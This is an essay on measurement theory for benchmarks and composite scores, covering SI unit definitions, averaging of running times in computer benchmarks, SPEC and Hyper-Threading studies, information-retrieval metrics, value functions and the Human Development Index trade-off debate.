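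The definition of the unit changed in the same way. The kelvin used to be defined by setting the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist, at exactly 273.16 kelvin. The SI now fixes the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, so that one kelvin corresponds to a change in thermal energy of 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. According to NIST, the triple point of water now has to be measured, and its uncertainty at the time of the change was about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin.

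A realist would say that early thermometers measured a real property all along, while a follower of Mach would put more weight on the choices people made. Both can accept that the readings were useful before anyone could explain them, which is a reason not to demand a full physical meaning from every new metric. But the history of temperature doesn't justify leaving a score unexplained. Temperature became an established physical quantity because physicists compared instruments, investigated the disagreements and found laws connecting it with pressure, heat and work.

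### Light and radiation dose

Some official quantities depend on facts about people. The candela is the SI base unit of luminous intensity, which is roughly how bright a source appears from a given direction. Metrologists made it a base unit in 1954 because light is important in daily life. A source of green light at a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz has an intensity of 683 candelas if it emits one watt per steradian, the unit of solid angle. At the same power per steradian, a source of red light with a wavelength of 650 nanometres has an intensity of only about 73 candelas, because the eye is less sensitive to red, and an infrared source has an intensity of zero.

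These weights describe a standard observer, and real people's eyes differ from that observer and from one another. NIST calls the constant behind the candela a technical constant, which metrologists could in principle choose freely, unlike the speed of light. Luminous intensity is therefore a base quantity whose value depends partly on a convention about human vision, but it does not measure whether anybody likes bright light. A conventional weighting that expresses no preference does not clearly fit either of BenchCouncil's two options, physical significance or a value function.

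The sievert, the unit of radiation dose used for protecting people, is an even harder case. Physicists start with the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays. They multiply it by a factor for the biological effect of that type of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a committee of experts, sets this factor at 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles, so one milligray of alpha particles becomes 20 millisieverts. Both units are joules per kilogram, but they have separate names because confusing them could endanger people's health.

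To summarise the risk to a whole person, the ICRP also weights each organ. It raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 in its 1990 recommendations to 0.12 in 2007. A dose of 10 millisieverts to the breast alone contributed 0.5 millisieverts to the total under the old weights and 1.2 under the new ones, although the radiation and the tissue were the same. New evidence about cancer explains part of such changes. But the weights also reflect how bad a non-fatal cancer is compared with a fatal one and how much losing a year of life matters, and measuring radiation cannot determine either.

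The total therefore combines a physical measurement, a prediction about disease and a judgement about harm. It depends partly on people's preferences, even though it has a physical unit. It doesn't depend on them entirely, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Regulators can still use the total if they remember that a revised figure may reflect revised weights and not a change in exposure.

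Metrologists also accept units for effects they cannot yet explain. The World Health Organization defines International Units for the biological activity of certain medical substances because doctors need consistent doses and nobody understands the substances' mechanisms well enough to use SI units.

### Accuracy as a quantity

Accuracy is a quantity even though it is not measured in metres, seconds or joules. It is a ratio of two counts, and OIML classes both counts and such ratios as quantities of dimension one.

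Quantities of dimension one need not be of the same kind. OIML's examples include the number of turns in a coil, the friction factor and the mass fraction, which no one would compare with one another. NIST stresses that such quantities need an especially clear description because the unit does not identify them. BIPM, the international bureau in charge of the SI, improved the descriptions of quantities with the unit one in *The International System of Units* (2019) in August 2024, according to the document's version history.

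The count of correct answers even meets Campbell's standard. A model that solves 40 tasks in one test and 30 in another, with no tasks in common, has solved 70 altogether. However, *S. S. Stevens Revisited* argues that counts of real objects, such as apples or right answers, are at most ordinal because the objects vary in size. This is too strong for the count itself, since 70 answers are exactly twice as many as 35. The objection is fair when the count is read as an amount of ability, because the 70 tasks may include 50 that almost any model can solve.

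Accuracy behaves more like density than length. Combining two tests on which a model scores 0.9 gives 0.9, not 1.8. Density is a property of water because every sample has the same ratio of mass to volume. Accuracy is similarly regular across random samples from one large pool of tasks. If a model's true accuracy on the pool is 0.9, it will usually score within about six percentage points of that on a sample of 100 tasks. A different pool may give 0.6, so accuracy is a property of the model and the pool together.

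Even a perfectly stable ratio can be irrelevant to the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The share of a model's answers that contain the letter "e" is also a quantity of dimension one, and it would probably vary less from sample to sample than accuracy does.

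## When a combined number has a meaning of its own

BenchCouncil's first axiom allows a composite metric that has "inherent physical significance", but the 2024 paper never defines the phrase. Engineers and measurement theorists use three tests that could supply a definition. The first is whether the combination appears in a law or answers a question about the physical world. The second is whether its dimensions agree. The third is whether the statements people make with it stay true when someone changes the units or makes any other change that the scale type permits. A combination can pass one of these tests and fail another.

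### Laws, dimensions and changes of scale

A dimension is what different units for the same sort of quantity have in common. Seconds and hours both have the dimension of time. Physicists may multiply or divide quantities with different dimensions, as when they divide length by time to get speed, but they may not add, subtract or equate them. This rule lets a student catch some mistakes without an experiment. The distance an object falls from rest is half its acceleration times the square of the time. Multiplying metres per second squared by seconds squared gives metres, as it should. If the student forgets to square the time, the answer comes out in metres per second, so it cannot be a distance.

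If the student forgets the half instead, the dimensions still agree, but the answer is double the true distance. So agreement in dimensions doesn't show that a formula is right, or even that its result describes anything. Torque and energy have the same dimensions, but the sum of an engine's torque and the energy in its fuel doesn't describe anything about the car.

The organisation choosing between two computers could multiply each one's running time by its energy use. The first computer took 100 seconds and 20 kilojoules, which gives 2,000 kilojoule-seconds, and the second took 80 seconds and 28 kilojoules, which gives 2,240. Chip designers use this figure and call it the energy-delay product. It is dimensionally valid, and its unit, the joule-second, is also the unit of the Planck constant. Changing units multiplies both products by the same factor, so the first computer's product is 11%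 lower in any units. But the product doesn't describe anything either computer does. Using it to choose between them means valuing a 1% saving in time the same as a 1% saving in energy, which is a preference. Average power, by contrast, which is energy divided by time, determines how much cooling a computer needs.

A number can also have a physical meaning and still appear in meaningless statements. Mixing a litre of water at 20 degrees Celsius with a litre at 60 gives two litres at about 40, so the average of the two temperatures predicts the thermometer reading. "The mixture is halfway between the two" is also true in Fahrenheit, but "the mixture is twice as hot as the cooler litre" is true only in Celsius. An evaluator therefore has to apply this test to each statement made with a metric, rather than approve the metric once for every use.

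### The Maintainability Index

Software engineers have long used formulas that combine unlike counts. One of the best known is the Maintainability Index, which rates how easily programmers will be able to change a piece of software. Coleman and colleagues (1994), in *Using Metrics to Evaluate Software System Maintainability*, describe versions of it. A common one is:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

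L is the average number of lines per module, G is the average number of independent paths through a module's code, and V is the average Halstead volume, which grows with the amount of code and the variety of symbols in it. Researchers chose the constants by regression to match engineers' ratings of a small set of programs at Hewlett-Packard. A program with V = 1,000, G = 10 and L = 100 scores about 58. People usually take a score below 65 to mean that a program is hard to maintain and a score above 85 to mean that it is easy.

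*Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation* (Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton, 1995) sets conditions for any measure calculated from other measures. The measure should be based on an explicit model of how the attributes are related, have consistent dimensions, show no unexpected jumps, and use units and scale types correctly.

The index appears to break the condition about dimensions, because it subtracts a number of paths from the logarithm of a number of lines. An engineer can easily repair this by giving each constant a unit, such as 0.23 points per path. But the same repair works for any fitted formula, just as an exchange rate made it legitimate to subtract dollars from percentage points, so it is weak support for the index. Changes of scale also do limited damage. If somebody counts lines in thousands and leaves the constants alone, every program gains about 112 points.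 The order of the programs and the differences between them stay the same, but the cut-off at 65 is useless until somebody moves it.

The index is weakest on the explicit model, since no theory of how programmers work implies the logarithms or the coefficient 16.2. If a programmer splits every module of the example program in two, L and V roughly halve, G falls to about 5.5, and the score rises from 58 to about 74, past the cut-off. Whether the program has become easier to change depends on where the modules are split, which the formula doesn't measure. The index is easier to defend as a forecast, since engineers can check it against the hours that maintenance later takes.

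### Which computer is faster?

Running time has an obvious physical meaning, but computer scientists have argued for four decades about how to average it. Suppose machine A runs program 1 in 1 second and program 2 in 1,000 seconds, while machine B runs them in 10 seconds and 100 seconds.

Evaluators often divide each time by the time that a reference machine takes on the same program, so that long programs don't dominate short ones. Suppose machine A is the reference and machine B's normalised times on two programs are 10 and 0.1. B's arithmetic mean is 5.05 and A's is 1, so A looks about five times as fast. With B as the reference, A's normalised times are 0.1 and 10, so B looks about five times as fast. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook passage, works through this case and notes that the two results cannot both be correct.

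The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so for two numbers it is the square root. The square root of 10 × 0.1 is 1 whichever machine is the reference, so the machines are equally fast by the geometric mean. Adding the times gives a third result. A needs 1,001 seconds for both programs and B needs 110, so B is 9.1 times as fast.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. They derived it from three properties that such an average should have. The average of identical numbers should be that number, the order of the programs should not matter, and multiplying two sets of results program by program should multiply their averages. The last property makes the choice of reference irrelevant, because changing the reference only multiplies each program's results by a constant.

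The derivation for two programs is short. Let g(x, y) be the average of x and y. By the product property, g(x, y) = g(x, 1) × g(1, y). Order does not matter, so g(1, y) = g(y, 1). If we write f(x) for g(x, 1), then g(x, y) = f(x) × f(y). The average of two identical numbers must be that number, so f(x) × f(x) = x. Therefore f(x) is the square root of x, and g(x, y) is the square root of xy.

The proof is sound, so anyone who accepts all three properties has to use the geometric mean. But none of the properties concerns how long a user waits. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) instead took the time a computer needs for a specified amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance. Smith granted that the geometric mean gives the same answer whichever machine is the reference, but called it "consistently wrong".

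Smith took the main evidence from Fleming and Wallace's paper. In the table, the weights are 0.6 for program 1 and 0.4 for program 2.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the most time to run this mix of programs, yet it has the best geometric mean. Smith recommends adding up the times first and normalising afterwards, if at all. For speeds, such as millions of operations per second, Smith recommends the harmonic mean, which divides the number of values by the sum of their reciprocals. When the programs contain equal amounts of work, the harmonic mean equals the total work divided by the total time. If programs 1 and 2 each contain 100 million operations, machine A performs 200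 million in 1,001 seconds, or 0.2 million a second, and machine B performs 1.8 million a second.

### What total time leaves open

Smith's measure can only be calculated for a specific workload. The figure of 9.1 is for a user who runs each program once, and users with other workloads can get different results from the same two machines.

| Runs of program 1 for each run of program 2 | Time on A (seconds) | Time on B (seconds) | Result |
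|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 110 | B is 9.1 times as fast |
| 10 | 1,010 | 200 | B is 5.05 times as fast |
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 | A is 5.05 times as fast |

Both of the textbook's supposedly incompatible results appear here. Normalising to either machine, A or B, and taking the arithmetic mean gives the right answer for a workload on which that machine spends equal time on each program. The evaluator therefore changed the workload by switching the reference machine, without noticing.

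The geometric mean's tie between A and B is also correct for one workload, with 100 runs of program 1 for each run of program 2. But this does not give the geometric mean a physical meaning, as a third computer from Smith's article shows. That computer takes 20 seconds on each program, so its geometric mean is 20 seconds. The other two have geometric means of about 31.6 seconds, so it ranks first. On the workload that makes A and B equal, however, it takes 2,020 seconds and ranks last. No fixed mix of the two programs ranks all three computers as the geometric mean does.

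Eeckhout (2024), in *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, calls the geometric mean of speedups meaningless and proposes two forms of harmonic mean, each with a stated assumption about the workload. The equal-time form assumes that every program takes the same time on the baseline machine. In Smith's example, with A as the baseline, B's speedups are 0.1 and 10. Their harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (10 + 0.1), or about 0.2, so A is about five times as fast. The equal-work form assumes that every program contains the same amount of work, which makes B 9.1 times as fast in the same example. The two forms still rank the machines differently, but the choice between them depends on what users run, which a company can check in its logs.

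Defenders of the geometric mean have some practical arguments. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) objects that repeated improvements to one program have growing effects on the arithmetic mean of speedups and shrinking effects on the harmonic mean. Suppose two programs take equal time and an engineer doubles the speed of one of them twice. The geometric mean rises by 41% each time, while the harmonic mean rises by 33% and then by 20%. But the harmonic mean is right for anyone measuring total running time. The second doubling saves less time because the other program now accounts for most of the running time.

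*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares how fast different fixes for the same software faults run. It uses the geometric mean of the running-time ratios because neither fix in a pair is a natural baseline, and swapping the two only inverts that mean. This is a good reason to avoid the arithmetic mean of ratios, but it doesn't rule out dividing one total time by the other, which has the same symmetry.

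The choice of mean can decide which AI model ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how much AI agents can speed up existing programs. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, at 2.13 times the original speed, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest main score. That score ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean, provided a wrong or slower submission counts as no change. The two means can disagree when speedups are uneven. For example, an agent that makes one program in ten run 100 times as fast and leaves the others alone would have a geometric mean of 1.58 and a harmonic mean of 1.11. An agent that makes all ten run 1.3 times as fast would score 1.3 on both.

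The disagreement matters less when results are similar. Smith compares the means for two programs, one of which runs at 1 million operations a second. If the other runs at 2 million, the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means are 1.33 million, 1.41 million and 1.5 million. If the other runs at 1,000 million, they are about 2 million, 32 million and 500 million.

### What SPEC does

SPEC, a non-profit whose members include computer makers and universities, still uses the geometric mean in its current suites, SPEC CPU 2026. For a speed test, the software divides the reference machine's time on each program by the tested system's time. The reference machine, an older Lenovo server, needed 37,556 seconds for a program that plays the board game Othello, so a system that needs 2,956 seconds gets a ratio of 12.70. The suite's score is the geometric mean of its programs' ratios, and SPEC notes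 that using a different reference machine would not change the relative standing of two systems.

Each ratio has a plain physical meaning, but the combined score does not share it. Suppose a suite had two programs that took equal time on the reference machine, and a system ran one 144 times as fast and the other no faster. The system would score 12 but finish the pair only about twice as fast. Real systems are rarely so uneven. SPEC tells buyers that the best test is their own application with their own workload.

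In a public benchmark, the geometric mean does have the advantage that a vendor gains nothing by concentrating on the longest programs. In a suite of 13, doubling the speed of any one program raises the score by about 5.5%, however long it runs. Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026), who introduce the new suites in *SPEC CPU*, hope that having more programs will also reduce the reward for tuning a system to a single one. These reasons concern the design of a contest and don't depend on the score having a physical meaning. BenchCouncil's axiom would then require a value function, and Zhan and colleagues classed the formula of an earlier SPEC suite as one.

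### Measuring the computer and crediting the processor

Even a plain running time can mislead someone who attributes it to the wrong part of the computer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance*, a BenchCouncil study that used SPEC's previous suite, CPU 2017. They first tested one Intel Xeon processor in systems with different compilers, operating systems, memory, disks and memory settings, and added results that SPEC had published. Scores varied by 12.16% to 436.80% on individual programs and by 84.54% to 144.46% on whole suites.

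A score that can more than double on the same processor is not a property of that processor. SPEC itself describes the 2026 suites as intentionally depending on more than the processor, and its rules require a published result to describe every condition that affects performance. Madhav and colleagues reply to an earlier version of the BenchCouncil study, *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation* (2024), by Wang, Fan and colleagues. They object that it wrongly assumes SPEC dictates compiler settings, thread counts and operating systems, and they compare the suite to a tape measure, which does not dictate what people measure. The reply is fair on this point, but Madhav and colleagues also introduce the suite as one "for measuring processor performance", which encourages the interpretation that the BenchCouncil group criticises.

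Wang and colleagues then compared the Xeon with the ARM-based Kunpeng 920 and divided the variation in scores among its sources. The table shows the results with SPEC's usual breakdown and with one that also accounts for the data, the number of threads, the compiler settings and the rest of the system.

| Source of variation | SPEC's breakdown | Fuller breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 0.09% | 1.38% |
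| Program, or all other components | 78.57% | 84.89% |
| Interaction with the processor | 8.14% | 13.58% |
| Unexplained | 13.19% | 0.15% |

With SPEC's breakdown, the processor's effect was too small to distinguish from the unexplained variation. The fuller breakdown leaves almost no variation unexplained, which is good evidence that the researchers had found what made the scores vary in their experiment. The processor's small shares are much less informative, because they depend on which processors were compared. These two differed by only about 2% on SPEC's floating-point speed tests with the usual settings. Comparing a new processor with a twenty-year-old one would give the processor a far larger share.

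The researchers also treat the breakdown as incomplete if any component's effect fails a significance test. That condition is too strict, because even a perfectly controlled experiment would fail it if two processors were equally fast.

### The Hyper-Threading result

The study's main case is Hyper-Threading, an Intel feature that lets each processor core work on two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. The test machine had 28 cores, so it could run 56 threads at once with the feature on. Wang and colleagues first compared running 56 threads with Hyper-Threading on to running 28 with it off, following what they describe as SPEC's rules. The machine was about 10% slower with Hyper-Threading on.

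They then gave both versions of the machine the same settings. Ten programs, ten sets of input data, three compiler settings and 60 thread counts made 18,000 combinations, and so 36,000 runs for the two versions. On average, Hyper-Threading now made the machine 1.8% faster. The effect depended heavily on the number of threads.

| Number of threads | Effect of Hyper-Threading |
|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 6.54% to 13.48% slower |
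| 29 to 56 | 8.57% to 21.56% faster |
| More than 56 | Less than 2.5% either way |

This is convincing evidence that the 10% loss should not be attributed to Hyper-Threading alone, because the number of threads also changed. The first comparison is still useful to an owner who wants to know the effect of turning on Hyper-Threading and doubling the number of threads to match.

The 1.8% is harder to interpret. This figure, which Wang and colleagues call the ground truth, is an average over a set of combinations they assembled. In that set, 28 of the 60 thread counts fall in the range where Hyper-Threading does harm. An owner who always runs 20 threads would do better with Hyper-Threading off, while one who always runs 50 would do better with it on. The average describes a machine that runs every thread count equally often, and Wang and colleagues give no evidence that owners use their machines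 that way.

The choice of programs also matters. When the researchers applied the same method to ten small test programs, the machine was about 14% slower with Hyper-Threading on. The Xeon was also slower than the Kunpeng on SPEC's programs but faster on the small ones. Results stayed within 4% when the researchers changed only the compiler settings, so their method does remove one source of confusion. But it doesn't give the processor a single speed that holds for all software.

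The researchers tested their own method against a target they had defined themselves. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, they counted how often each method's 99% confidence interval contained the 1.8% figure. Their method's interval contained it 99.08% of the time with 110 combinations, while randomly assigning combinations to the two versions took 14,000 to reach 98.86%. The reduction is believable because testing both versions under identical settings cancels much of the variation. The 0% they report for SPEC's method means less because that method compares different thread counts and so estimates a different quantity.

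### Averaging the quality of search results

Averaging scores is harder to justify in information retrieval, the study of search engines, than averaging seconds, because researchers disagree over whether the scores have equal steps. One common score, the reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. It is 1 if that result comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.2 if fifth.

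Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) argue in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that researchers should average only scores on an interval scale, and that reciprocal rank scores are not on one. Moving the first relevant result from first place to second lowers the score by half a point, while moving it from second to third lowers it by only a sixth, and there is no evidence that the first drop is three times as bad. They propose listing all the possible scores and spacing them evenly. For a page of five results, the scores become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, with 0 for a page that has no relevant result.

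Suppose search engine X puts the first relevant result first in one search and fifth in another, while engine Y puts it second both times. X has the better average reciprocal rank, 0.6 to 0.5. If ranks one to five instead get evenly spaced scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, X still averages 0.6 but Y averages 0.8. The dispute has practical consequences, because when Ferrante and colleagues converted several common scores to even spacing, it changed about a quarter of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

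Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that the numbers need not be evenly spaced if there is an outside reason for each of them. In his view, a score represents how useful a page of results is to a person. Reciprocal rank fits someone who reads from the top and stops at the first useful result, because finding one useful result in five read is a rate of 0.2. This is a strong objection to the proposed remedy, since even spacing also assumes something about users, that moving the first useful result from first place to second hurts them exactly as much as moving it from fourth to fifth.

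Moffat's reply gives each score a meaning, but it does not settle how to average them. A person who makes both searches on X reads six results to find two useful ones, a rate of 0.33. On Y the same person reads four, a rate of 0.5. If reading effort is what matters, Smith's argument about computer speeds applies here too, and Y is better despite its lower average reciprocal rank. X could still be better for people who greatly value seeing a useful result ranked first. Researchers would have to study how people search and how satisfied they are afterwards to learn which description fits.

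## Composites defined by a value function

Under BenchCouncil's first axiom, a composite metric must either describe something in the world or be defined by a value function. Zhan and colleagues require only that this function be explicit. Decision theorists require more, because some preferences can't be represented by any value function, and others can be represented by one but not by a weighted sum, which is the form most composite scores take.

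### When a value function exists

Suppose a buyer is choosing among AI models. A value function V gives each model a number so that V(a) is at least as large as V(b) exactly when the buyer finds model a at least as good as model b. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with several criteria, gives two conditions for such a function. The buyer's preferences must be complete, meaning the buyer can compare every pair of models, even if only to call them equally good. They must also be transitive: if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

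For a finite list of models, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The evaluator can score each model by counting how many models on the list it is at least as good as.

A rule that looks sensible can break the second condition. Suppose a buyer chooses the more accurate of two models if their costs differ by less than $1 per task, and the cheaper one otherwise. Model X solves 70% of tasks at $2 each, Y solves 75% at $2.80, and Z solves 80% at $3.60. The buyer prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but also X to Z, because Z costs $1.60 more than X. Although the buyer's rule is explicit, no value function can represent it, because X's value would have to be both lower and higher than Z's.

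When measures can take any value in a range, even complete and transitive preferences may have no value function that represents them. For example, a buyer might always choose the safer model, however small the difference, and use cost only to break ties. A value function would have to give each level of safety its own interval of numbers to rank the different costs, but the number line can't hold that many non-overlapping intervals. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring preferences to be continuous. In practice, evaluators record a finite number of values, so some function will always fit. But this buyer would still accept no amount of money for a loss of safety, so no dollar amount can express what a point of safety is worth to them.

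### Value and risk

A value function of this kind represents only the order of the buyer's preferences, so squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms gives another function that fits those preferences just as well. If one model scores 80 and another 40, the buyer prefers the first, but it is meaningless to call it twice as good.

Decisions under risk need numbers that hold more information than the order of outcomes. Suppose the buyer can choose between a model with a certain value of 60 and a new one that is equally likely to have a value of 40 or 85. The new model's average is 62.5, so it seems the better choice. If the buyer takes logarithms first, the order of 40, 60 and 85 stays the same, but the new model's average corresponds to a value of only 58.3, so the certain 60 seems better. Both sets of numbers describe the buyer's preferences among known outcomes. An analyst has to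 ask the buyer about gambles to find out which set, if either, also describes the buyer's preferences among them.

Decision theorists call a function that passes this further test a utility function. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, ranks gambles as the buyer does. Only changing utility u to au + b, with a above zero, preserves all those rankings, so utility is on an interval scale.

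The distinction affects benchmarks because evaluators often calculate a value for each task and then average the values. They are in effect ranking gambles, since a user does not know which task will come next. The average is a guide to what the user wants only if the value function is a utility function.

### When the measures can be added

Most composite scores are sums. In the general form, the evaluator applies a separate function to each measure and adds the results: V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ). This is possible only if the measures are mutually preferentially independent, a term used by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who made the method standard in decision analysis in the 1970s. For any group of measures, the buyer's ranking of options that differ only within that group must not depend on the levels at which the other measures are fixed.

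Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate a failure with the example of a meal. Many diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no one can score the wine without knowing the main course.

With three measures, the failure can be less obvious. A company that answers customers' questions might pay 8 dollars more for ten more percentage points of accuracy if answers arrive within a second, but prefer the cheaper model if they arrive after an hour, when most customers have left. Higher accuracy, lower cost and faster answers are each still an improvement. However, the trade-off between accuracy and cost depends on speed, so no sum of three separate scores can represent the company's preferences.

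According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of measures. The company could replace accuracy and speed with the share of customers who get a correct answer before they leave, and then trade that off against cost. This is often good advice, and it also makes the company say why it wants accuracy and speed.

Independence is necessary for a sum. It is also sufficient if at least three measures affect the preferences and their levels are fine enough for a change in one to offset a change in another. Gérard Debreu proved the classic result in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, using continuity. David Krantz and colleagues later derived the same form algebraically, building on Luce and Tukey's method for loudness. Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) argues that the algebraic approach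 is preferable.

With only two such measures, independence is not enough. Gonzales gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition, which is also required, fails. The Thomsen condition is Luce and Tukey's double cancellation with "equally good" in place of "at least as great". The preferences of a buyer who cares only about accuracy and cost must therefore satisfy both independence and the Thomsen condition.

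When these conditions hold, the functions in the sum are interval scales with a common unit, as in Luce and Tukey's method.

The additive form also covers products and ratios of positive scores, because a value function represents only order. A product ranks models the same way as the sum of the scores' logarithms. For example, *Cost-of-Pass* divides cost by success rate to get the cost per correct answer, which ranks models exactly as the logarithm of the cost minus the logarithm of the success rate does.

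### Weights as rates of exchange

Analysts find the functions by asking people about trade-offs. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing among five offices that differ in commuting time, the share of clients living nearby, services, size and rent. One office is eliminated because it is no better than another on any point and worse on most. A second is eliminated because its only advantage over another office is 50 dollars a month in rent.

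Of the three remaining offices, one has a 20-minute commute and the others have 25-minute commutes. The analyst asks how many more clients would have to live near the office with the shorter commute to make up for five more minutes of travel. The consultant says eight percentage points, from 70% to 78%. The analyst can now replace that office with an equally good imaginary one that has a 25-minute commute and 78% of clients nearby, so all three have the same commute. After three more similar questions about services and size, one office is at least as good as the others on every remaining criterion.

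The answers also measure the consultant's preferences. Suppose the consultant, starting from 78%, would want ten more points to make up for the same five minutes. The step from 70% to 78% is then worth as much to the consultant as the step from 78% to 88%, because each makes up for the same loss. An analyst can mark out equal steps of value this way, much as a surveyor marks out equal lengths with a rod.

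The weights in a composite metric set how much of one measure is worth giving up for more of another. "Accuracy matters more than cost" has no definite meaning until somebody says how much accuracy and how much cost, yet people often give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3 for that reason. Almost anyone would pay one cent for ten more percentage points of accuracy, but few would pay a million dollars a task for one more point.

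Suppose model A solves 90% of tasks at $10 per task and model B solves 80% at $2 per task. Let a model's value be its accuracy in percentage points minus k times its cost per task in dollars, where k is the number of percentage points the buyer would give up to save one dollar per task. A scores 90 − 10k and B scores 80 − 2k, so they tie when k is 1.25. A wins by 80 to 78 when k is 1, and B wins by 76 to 70 when k is 2.

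Some buyers can calculate k instead of choosing it by feel. If each wrong answer costs a company 80 dollars, ten more percentage points of accuracy save it an average of 8 dollars a task. That equals the price difference between A and B, so the models tie. For a loss of L dollars per wrong answer, k is 100/L. The company's accounts then determine the weight, so the company can be mistaken about it.

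### How rescaling changes the winner

Evaluators who don't want to choose an exchange rate often rescale each measure so that the worst model in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then take a plain average. This looks neutral because it removes the units and treats the measures equally.

When only A and B are compared, A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for cost, B scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for cost, and they tie at 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding a third model.

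| Models compared | Score of A | Score of B | Implied k (points per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| A, B and a model with 40% at 11 dollars | 0.56 | 0.90 | 5.56 |
| A, B and a model with 80% at 50 dollars | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Neither new option is worth buying. The first is less accurate and more expensive than both A and B, and the second is no more accurate than B but costs 25 times as much. Yet adding the first makes B the winner and adding the second makes A the winner, although A and B have not changed.

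The last column shows why. Equal weights on rescaled measures make the full accuracy range count as much as the full cost range, so k is the accuracy range divided by the cost range. Adding the 40% model widens the accuracy range from 10 points to 50, so each point counts for less. Adding the 50-dollar model widens the cost range from 8 dollars to 48, so each dollar counts for less.

This procedure is fully specified and gives an unambiguous result, so it would satisfy a rule that required only an explicit formula. But a buyer who followed it would have no stable preference between A and B, because the choice would depend on which bad models happened to be on the list.

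Fixing the ends of each range in advance solves this problem. If accuracy always runs from 0% to 100% and cost from 0 to 50 dollars, k is always 2 and B always beats A. But by choosing the ends, the evaluator also chooses an exchange rate. With an upper limit of 100 dollars, k would be 1 and A would win.

### The Human Development Index

The best-documented dispute over the implicit trade-offs between a composite's components concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990 to compare countries. It combines life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of income per person, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when it became their geometric mean.

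UNDP made the change because the old formula allowed a gain in one score to fully offset an equal loss in another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 had an index of 0.63 and ranked above a country with 0.6 on all three. Under the new formula, the first country gets 0.43 and the second still gets 0.6.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated the value that the new formula implied for a year of life. He measured it as the extra income per person that would keep a country's index constant if life expectancy fell by one year. This was 51 cents a year in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3% of average income, 5.51 dollars in Liberia, and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's.

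These figures follow from the formula. Let Y be income and L life expectancy, and let Y₀ and L₀ be the levels that score zero. Under the geometric mean, a year of life expectancy is worth

Y × ln(Y/Y₀) ÷ (L − L₀)

dollars of annual income. The 2010 index set the zeros at 163 dollars and 20 years. Zimbabwe had an income of 176 dollars and a life expectancy of 47 years, which gives 176 × 0.077 ÷ 27, or about 50 cents. The result is tiny because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the zero point, where the logarithm of Y/Y₀ is close to zero. With the same end points, the old formula would have valued a year at a fixed share of income in every country, so the highest value would have been 460 times the lowest.

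In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion calculated what Zimbabwe would need to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It would need a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an income of 240 dollars, with the other two unchanged. The index therefore favors raising income, which its creators can hardly have intended after arguing for two decades that development is more than economic growth. Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

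### The reply from the index's defenders

Francisco Rodríguez, who led UNDP's research on the index, rejected the calculation's premise. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010) wrote that the HDI measures capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be, and should not be read as a measure of utility or social welfare. On his reading, the huge differences between countries show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. A longer version, *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa*, defends the geometric mean with the case of a country struck by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should give health more emphasis than before, but under the old formula a gain in the health score counted the same whether health was good or bad.

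Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez could not both dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant and defend the new formula for improving them. Trade-offs are ratios of marginal weights, so every composite index has them, whatever its makers intend. Ravallion also pointed to another formula, the Chakravarty index, which makes the scores imperfect substitutes without such extreme results.

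Ravallion's argument is stronger than Rodríguez's. If the HDI is an index of capabilities, the 51-cent figure implies that one extra dollar a year does as much for a Zimbabwean's capabilities as nearly two more years of life expectancy. That could be true or false, and Rodríguez offered no evidence for it.

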